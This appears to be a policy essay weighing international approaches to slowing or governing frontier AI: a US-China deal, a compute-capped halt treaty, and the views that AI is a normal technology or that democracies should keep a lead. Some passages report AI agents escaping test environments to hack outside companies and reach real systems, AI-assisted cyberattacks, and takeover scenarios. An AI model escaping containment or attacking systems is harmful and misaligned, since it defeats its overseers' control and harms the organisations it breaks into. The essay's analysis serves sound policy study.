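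In 2026 the American government showed it could act fast at home. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models because of officials' concerns. The blogger thezvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that these measures would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

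That summer's main safety crisis had less encouraging results. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own and also paused. Both companies largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

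Private companies can pause without asking a foreign government. A treaty takes longer, and by the time officials have drafted one, the companies may have fixed the particular fault and the alarm may have faded. A crisis could also drive the countries apart. If a Chinese system caused a disaster in the United States, Americans might be more likely to demand sabotage than joint inspections.

### Why one company cannot do it alone

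On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

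The frontier AI developers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. They also did not mention China. The statement shows that many of the people building these systems want governments to be able to slow AI development, but not that they would support Plan A.

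A company that slowed down alone could soon lose its lead. Hamamoto reports that when the AI Futures Project graded its earlier forecasts, it found that the leading companies had been no more than about two months apart. Plan A describes a scenario in which the leading American company pauses, its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they can use 20 per cent of their compute for safety research and still move faster than China, and the race to automate AI research resumes.

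According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic wants the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to pace development together. A company might still pause on its own to improve its security, but its competitors could keep training in the meantime.

Eli Lifland, another of Plan A's authors, has compared the deal with the alternatives, assuming that people attempt each from early 2029. Hamamoto gives his estimates, along with the range of odds that five of the authors put on each course actually happening:

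| Course | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding such a takeover | Odds of the course happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified deal with China (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's AI projects | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

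Lifland has little confidence in the precise numbers but is confident that the deal is by far the best of the four. If he is roughly right, a careful leading company helps somewhat but gains only about a month compared with a race.

### Political will and trust

The table also shows how unlikely the authors think their own plan is. They still put the odds of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, which was recorded as the statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out, a few weeks after Plan A.

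Other forecasts are hardly more optimistic. In August 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave the United States and China a 17 per cent chance by 2030, and a 42 per cent chance by 2040, of joining a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). A treaty much weaker than Plan A would count. These forecasts predate the 2026 summits, and by September 2026 fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Gewirtz and Sheehan, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), still thought that neither country was ready to slow down. Campbell, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

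When people object that America or China would never do it, thezvi replies, "Not with that attitude." This is a fair point, since an unlikely plan can still be the best one available. But on these odds, a government deciding whether to work on slower, broader institutions can't rely on a quick deal to give it time to build them.

The plan also depends on leaders believing that superintelligence is near. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. A president who agreed with Lee would have no reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

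Plan A attracts China by offering it American research and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the United States insisted on keeping a decisive lead, China would see the deal as containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept permanent second place, and concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal.

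Plan A proposes dividing the advantages. China gets the algorithms, while the United States keeps 35 per cent of the world's compute and robots, compared with 20 per cent for China and 45 per cent for everyone else. That might satisfy two governments that feared losing control more than they feared each other, but an American president who expected to win the race safely would think it a bad deal. Friedman is right that inspectors can't settle the division, because they can only check that each side is keeping to one it has already accepted.

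Plan A says that it works without trust, which is plausible for counting chips. Trust will be harder to do without when the evidence is ambiguous. If a monitoring device in a Chinese data centre stops reporting for two days, Chinese officials may call it a fault and American officials may suspect a secret training run. Someone then has to decide whether to restart the race over it.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match the rules. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slowing American companies should slow Chinese progress too. Congress could begin this without another country's agreement, but the United States would then need to reach a deal before China caught up. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that China would catch up in around six months if American companies stopped completely. A partial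 slowdown would leave more time for diplomacy.

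## The case for halting development first and building consensus afterwards

Plan A would let AI research resume within about a year and then try to steer it. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop earlier and wait much longer before restarting. They agree with the slow view about how much work remains, from learning to align a superintelligence to deciding who should control one. But they don't expect anyone to finish that work while companies and countries are racing, so they would halt the race first and do the work during the halt.

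### Why stop before the experts agree

Halting development first requires less of experts at the start. Governments need only believe that the danger is serious, and Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be more than enough to justify a halt. Industries such as nuclear power already take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. The harder question of what would make superintelligence safe can wait if nobody is building it.

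Nobody can reliably predict when a new AI system will become dangerous, so governments that prefer to wait until AI looks more dangerous may act too late. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft agreement, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where a driver who can't see the edge should brake early.

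A late halt would also be harder to enforce. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Governments that expect inspections could also use the delay to hide some of their chips.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their agreement would probably work if governments adopted it then. At the time, it was not obvious that existing systems could speed up the creation of superintelligence. That is much less true now, because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A ban on training would leave those systems running, and Scher and colleagues concede that it might be impossible to verify that nobody is using such systems for forbidden research.

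### What the draft agreement would do

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto a decision by the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside.

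The limits on training depend on how many operations a run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

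The upper limit is low enough that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, but nobody could give one more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

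Countries would also have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. With fast, low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. So an unregistered cluster just under the threshold could easily handle small experiments, but a banned run would be very slow.

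The draft gives countries 120 days to register everything, but an appendix sets out a more cautious timetable. Inspectors would account for clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day, those of 100 by the hundredth, and the smallest only in the second year. For most sizes, this is about as long as the cluster would need to complete a banned run. The very largest sites are exceptions, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Inspectors would need to be at those sites when the agreement took effect.

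A country that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. This makes the procedure weakest against the two countries most able to cheat, although a refusal would look suspicious and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites.

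Members would respond to violations with sanctions first. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the data centres of any country building superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so a country that wanted to restart the race would gain almost nothing by leaving.

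### Why a limit on compute needs a limit on research

A cap on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 cap in a little over four years. A developer could then train it in two years on 16 unregistered chips. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller machines, and eventually for home computers.

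Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that, or a new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could break the agreement with hardly any warning.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on designing better AI chips, because a more efficient data centre is easier to hide. Researchers could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering materials.

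Verifying the research ban would be much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside former AI companies. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might well expose a large secret project, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice. Scher calls the methods a "kitchen sink approach" and says verifying the ban is one of the plan's big question marks.

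The method also relies on humans doing the research. A government can interview 5,000 people, but if AI systems do most of the work, it has to find out what millions of copies of those systems are working on. Every year of automation before a halt makes the research ban harder to check.

### Why the halt might last decades

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows whether alignment will take decades, and governments can always end a halt early. A five-year halt might reduce the danger a great deal and still be too short. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

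Some companies hope to shorten the wait by getting AI to do the alignment research, as Plan A also proposes. Scher and colleagues object that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may be dangerous before anyone has solved it. Developers would also have to build systems that try to help, or get useful work out of systems that don't. Scher and colleagues allow that very careful developers might succeed, but they call the approach an irresponsible gamble.

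The choice between a long halt and a managed advance depends mainly on whether people can safely get good alignment research from human-level AI. If they can, a ban on building it would give up the best available tool. Otherwise, the advance could produce a convincing but wrong solution, and people might not discover the mistake until it was too late to correct.

### How governments might get there

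Scher and colleagues know that no government will sign their draft tomorrow, so they sketch a route to it in stages:

1. **Build confidence.** The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Their governments start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. **Share information.** The two countries set up secure lines between senior officials, notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems.
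3. **Negotiate and test.** They negotiate the limits and try out methods of checking how the other side uses its chips.
4. **Halt.** The full agreement takes effect.
5. **Solve the problems.** Researchers work on alignment while governments prepare for the social and political effects of superintelligence.
6. **Build carefully.** Developers create superintelligence using what everyone has learned.

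Scher and colleagues give no dates for the stages and present the route as one possibility, not a recommendation. MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* favours a similar order, in which countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict AI, and later use it to halt development.

A halt that comes fourth may not come quickly, because the first three stages closely resemble ordinary arms control, and companies would keep training throughout. Scher and colleagues think that secure monitoring devices inside the chips would take two to five years to develop. Frightened governments could act sooner, because the draft requires owners to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors can't adequately check. That would be quick but very expensive, since it would also shut down AI services that people and businesses use every day.

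### How a halt would end

The best-known answer is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". It has 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as AI pioneer Hinton and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

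Both conditions are vague, which probably helped such different people to sign. The statement doesn't define "broad", or specify whether strong support in America would count if most Indians were opposed. The words "will be done" also mean that scientists would have to judge the builders as well as the method, because they might agree that a method of building superintelligence is safe but doubt that a particular company will follow it.

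Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions. Alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over several years, and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should be able to prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A cautious international project would then build superintelligence under global monitoring. These conditions are more useful than the statement's two, but someone still has to decide when the world has met them.

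Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. Some had a fixed term, and all let countries leave, with notice periods ranging from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty. None set out criteria for deciding that the agreement had achieved its purpose and should end. That is understandable for a treaty on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but most proposals for an AI halt assume that development will resume.

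Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** Does the condition track whether AI has really become safe to develop, even when companies are trying hard to meet it on paper?
- **Sovereignty.** Can a country still leave if its view of the risks changes?
- **Verifiability.** Can every government tell whether the world has met the condition?
- **Precedent.** Has something similar worked before?

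Finke ranks them in that order for governments that fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The ratings show how hard it is to satisfy all four:

| Condition for easing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
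| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date is easy to check but isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. The second condition should probably be rated lower for accuracy. As Finke acknowledges, a lack of accidents while AI is under limits is weak evidence of how safe AI would be without them. Someone who wanted to keep the halt could also cause an incident on purpose.

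Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, and the obvious way to measure it is to ask a panel of experts, but governments would first have to agree on the question. If they asked for the overall chance of catastrophe, a government might reject the answer because it cared more about unemployment than rogue AI, or because it was more willing than the panel to take risks. Finke expects some governments would refuse to sign if a panel could overrule them.

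The panel could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems. But developers could then pass the test without making AI safe. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers from a protected AI system, and none found a method that worked on all ten questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had agreed to lift a halt after the first test, they would have lifted it too soon.

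Finke therefore recommends settling the details later. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for easing them. This borrows from the ozone treaties, where governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and accepted binding limits two years later, but Finke would impose the limits first and use the study to work out how to end them.

Finke would also let a country leave after four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build. With a longer notice period, the outsider could finish before the members were free to respond.

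That reasoning depends on the size of the cap. Finke assumes that a run at the limit needs a large, modern data centre. Under the 10^24 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a thousand H100s could complete such a run in 12 days, and an outsider could install those in an ordinary building. By Finke's logic, the notice period should then be much shorter than four months. Scher and colleagues have the opposite worry, and chose 12 months to allow enough time to remove the chips of a country that leaves.

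### What a halt would cost

The most obvious objection is that a long halt would delay great benefits, perhaps including cures for most diseases. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's AI and developing specialised systems, and that no benefit justifies a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

A rough calculation shows when that reply works. About 60 million people die each year, and the calculation makes the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. If a halt removed a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence killing 8 billion people, it would save 800 million lives on average, about as many as would be lost during a 13-year delay. At a 5 per cent risk, the break-even delay is less than seven years. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a halt at the 10 per cent risk could last about 130 years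 before more lives were lost than saved. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would favour a longer halt. But someone who expects enormous medical benefits and a small risk can reasonably support a short halt and oppose one that lasts decades.

Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think that racing is worse for freedom, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also point to inspections that democracies already accept. For example, every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident government inspectors.

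Inspecting data centres needn't be more oppressive than that. After twenty years, though, training might take so little computing power that a government could enforce the halt only by monitoring everyone's computers. Scher and colleagues would restrict research largely to avoid this, which in effect means monitoring a few thousand researchers now instead of billions of people later. If research continued despite the ban, governments might end up monitoring both groups.

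Scientists would object to the research ban on principle. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that it has precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also treated cryptography as a weapon for export purposes until it gave up in 1996. This is not encouraging, because cryptography, like much AI research, consists of ideas that people can test on ordinary computers.

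### Political will

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet want such an agreement. They note that the market for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was worth about $10 billion when governments restricted them, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison is loose, since it sets the size of a market against the stock market value of a company, but companies clearly have far more to lose this time. They reply that a leader who understood the danger would act, and that a draft should be ready when one does.

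The mood has since shifted. In 2026, after the AI employees' appeal and several incidents with rogue AI, MIRI wrote that a global conversation about AI had begun. In September, world leaders spoke about the superintelligence race at the United Nations. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. That week, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. All this makes a slowdown easier to imagine, but it is still far from a 10^24 cap, which would require the leading companies to stop training anything like their current products.

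### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Some past moratoriums have been lifted, and others have become permanent. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety rules. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out.

An AI halt could easily follow the German pattern. If an advanced AI could hide its intentions, its developers might never be able to prove that it was safe. People who wanted to protect their jobs would also have a reason to keep the halt, whatever the scientists concluded. If chips kept accumulating, the first companies to resume training could make a sudden leap, so governments might become more afraid of lifting the halt the longer it lasted.

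The draft partly addresses the last problem by restricting research on better chips and letting the council limit how many chips factories make each year. Governments could also raise the cap in small steps, as Finke suggests. If they raised it tenfold every two years, it would take eight years to get from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, and they could stop whenever a new model worried them. People who think nobody should ever build superintelligence would not object to a permanent halt.

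The proposals differ in what happens when governments can't agree. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto any loosening, so the halt continues by default. Finke's version lapses after five years unless the parties accept new conditions or agree to a two-year extension, so a country that wanted to race could end the halt by refusing both. Which rule is better depends on whether restarting too early would be a worse mistake than never restarting.

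Finke mentions a possible compromise, in which the treaty would move to the next phase once a chosen group of signatories agreed. No single government could then keep the halt going forever. But the United States and China would have to give up their vetoes over the most important decision in the treaty, and neither is likely to do that willingly.

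## The case that agreement need not come before capabilities spread

The slow view, the two-country deal and the halt all assume that governments must agree on something before too many people can build or run dangerous AI. There are two arguments against this deadline. One is that AI changes the world slowly enough for governments to write rules as problems appear. The other is that democracies can stay ahead of their rivals and negotiate later from a position of strength.

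### A gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor made the first argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they think it is a mistake to treat it as something like a new species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it can also be unpredictable.

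*AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and using the bomb helped to end a war quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such moment for AGI. A company that announces AGI will still have to turn it into useful products, and its customers will have to retrain their workers and reorganise. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 per cent a year, and it transformed the world because that growth continued for decades.

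If this view is right, governments don't need a treaty ready for the day AGI arrives. They could regulate AI in hospitals, banks and armies as each begins to use it, and correct the rules that fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. An AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher, but it can't experiment on patients unless somebody allows it. They think companies have strong commercial reasons to supervise their AI, and that regulators can add to those reasons where necessary.

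Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a weakness in this argument. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's agents, got out of security tests and reached real computer systems. The companies had not meant to give them that power. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so ordinary security might have stopped them. People can still decide how much power to give an AI, but they have to enforce that decision against a system that may find ways around it.

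### Attackers don't wait for adoption

In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption by firms doesn't slow criminals. Their case on misuse rests instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

Proponents of this view argue that trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands would be burdensome and achieve little. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and rival states can match the best models within months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license every release. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on those controls would have no other defence.

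The history of computer security gives this view some support. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But earlier transitions were painful, and teenagers took down some of the biggest shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up.

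The comparison with uranium is too simple, because training a frontier model still takes an enormous number of chips. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the best model of the day needs a huge data centre, which governments can find. But a government that wants to keep one particular ability from terrorists, such as help with making smallpox, has to control a system that gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world where bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

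### Preparing defences

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wider spread an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to build defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling AI's spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks useful applications.

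Defenders can prepare for cyberattacks by getting the best model early, running it on their own software and repairing the flaws it finds before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025.

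Security fixes protect only the organisations that install them. Toner therefore suggests a large programme to teach operators of power grids and other vital services about the coming threats and help them rebuild their security. Governments would also need plans for restoring services after a major attack. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and small businesses, and pay outside experts who report flaws.

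Biological defences can work at several points. AI might give a terrorist the knowledge to make a pathogen, but the terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make custom DNA can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. If an attack succeeds anyway, disease monitoring can detect the outbreak earlier, and stockpiled masks can protect people until there is a treatment. Toner also wants research on broad antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, because nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would choose.

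How much of this is possible depends on the length of the buffer. In the invented case of the January 2027 model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, an open-weight equivalent follows about a year later. If tests reveal the danger three months before release, defenders have about 15 months. They could probably buy masks and start screening more DNA orders in that time, but they almost certainly couldn't develop a universal flu vaccine.

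Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Toner acknowledges that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Her argument doesn't cover the danger of AI taking control, and she thinks devices for verifying an agreement between the United States and China could be promising. So her case against controlling misuse by limiting access is compatible with a treaty on frontier training.

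Preparation can be slow too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies, legislatures and private organisations to act, and that the American federal government is bad at organising this. But a country can begin preparing without anyone else's consent, which is one advantage over a treaty.

### The cyberattacks of 2026

In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

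Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The attackers were using programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in. Security professionals had designed these programs to test their clients' defences. The most prominent one, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

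Attackers don't need the best AI models for hacking. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says older open models work well enough for many groups (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

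This evidence gives Narayanan and Kapoor considerable support. None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC officials wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easier to detect, although future programs may be stealthier. A treaty signed that autumn could not have recalled the downloaded models, so defenders would have needed the same security measures anyway.

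But preventable attacks still succeed, and many of the victims had had years to fix these weaknesses. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Some security companies were turning away clients because they couldn't handle the number of incidents, according to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026), though not everyone in the industry agreed that it was struggling.

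Defenders also can't simply hand the work to AI. *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who says attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacking agent can tell whether a break-in worked, and it loses little if it fails. A defending agent works on live systems, has no clear sign of success and might shut down the business it is protecting. Johnson mentions outages that seem to have come partly from rushing to fix flaws found by AI.

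Good security practice can protect most companies from AI agents that look for flaws, but not all of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines connected to the internet, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of having a flaw that an AI agent would find. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If better maintenance reduces the chance for each machine to 0.01 per cent, the company's risk falls below 10 per cent, but an attacker who tried 1,000 such companies would still get into about 95.

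The November report may also be a poor guide to 2027, because it mostly describes what attackers could do with cheap models. On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two frontier models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in Britain, which used a network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Organisations that can't do this before attackers get similar models will have missed the chance to prepare that the buffer gave them.

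Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the dry brush. The comparison may hold for old software, which its owners can replace after an attack.

### Dangers that are harder to defend against

A society can survive 95 break-ins and learn from them, but one successful attack with a pathogen that spreads from person to person might kill millions. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. One small group can make a pathogen, while defenders may have to protect everyone. The internet's safety record is therefore weak evidence that waiting for problems to appear would work in biology.

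AI that does AI research is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because an AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt AI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they reply that research would still run into limits on compute, money and real-world data. But they concede that they could be wrong, and want early warning of self-improving AI. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated that the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement breaks it.

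A warning is useful only if governments are ready to act on it, and inspectors need time to prepare. So even someone who accepts most of the normal-technology view has a reason to prepare for an agreement now, as insurance against the case that Narayanan and Kapoor think unlikely.

### Keeping a lead and setting terms later

The second argument starts from nearly the opposite view of AI. In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028 and worries most about who will control them. China's government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and powerful AI could remove that need.

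Anthropic's strategy depends on compute. The company cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and training their models on the outputs of American models. American law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but it does not stop Chinese companies from using those chips over the internet when they are in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

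Anthropic thinks that closing these routes might extend the United States' lead from several months to 12 to 24 months. Models that American companies released in 2028 would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use the time to write the rules, and American companies would feel less pressure to skip safety tests. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go best while the United States is well ahead.

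Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the coalition that would follow. Democracies would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety testing, defend each other, and admit any country that met their standards. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. The plan would still produce an international agreement, but the members would settle its terms before China had a say.

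Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can keep a lead in AI. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and they can't all keep secrets. Anthropic answers that knowledge isn't enough, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and discover better methods. That advantage could protect a lead at the frontier, but it wouldn't stop attackers who use older models. Toner notes that export controls can limit who builds giant data centres but can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement.

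Being ahead also may not be enough to set the terms. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

### A race that both sides could lose

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the strategy could be fatal. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) responds to an earlier version, in which Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain an advantage by "scaling quickly". Tegmark expects China to respond by racing too, and both sides to take less care. He calls this a "suicide race" because an uncontrollable AGI would destroy both sides, whoever built it first.

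The argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark thinks this is very likely, partly because developers mostly train models to avoid harmful output, which may leave them with harmful goals. Amodei agrees that people could lose control but thinks careful developers can avoid it. Someone who shares that confidence, and fears permanent dictatorship more than rogue AI, could reasonably prefer the race.

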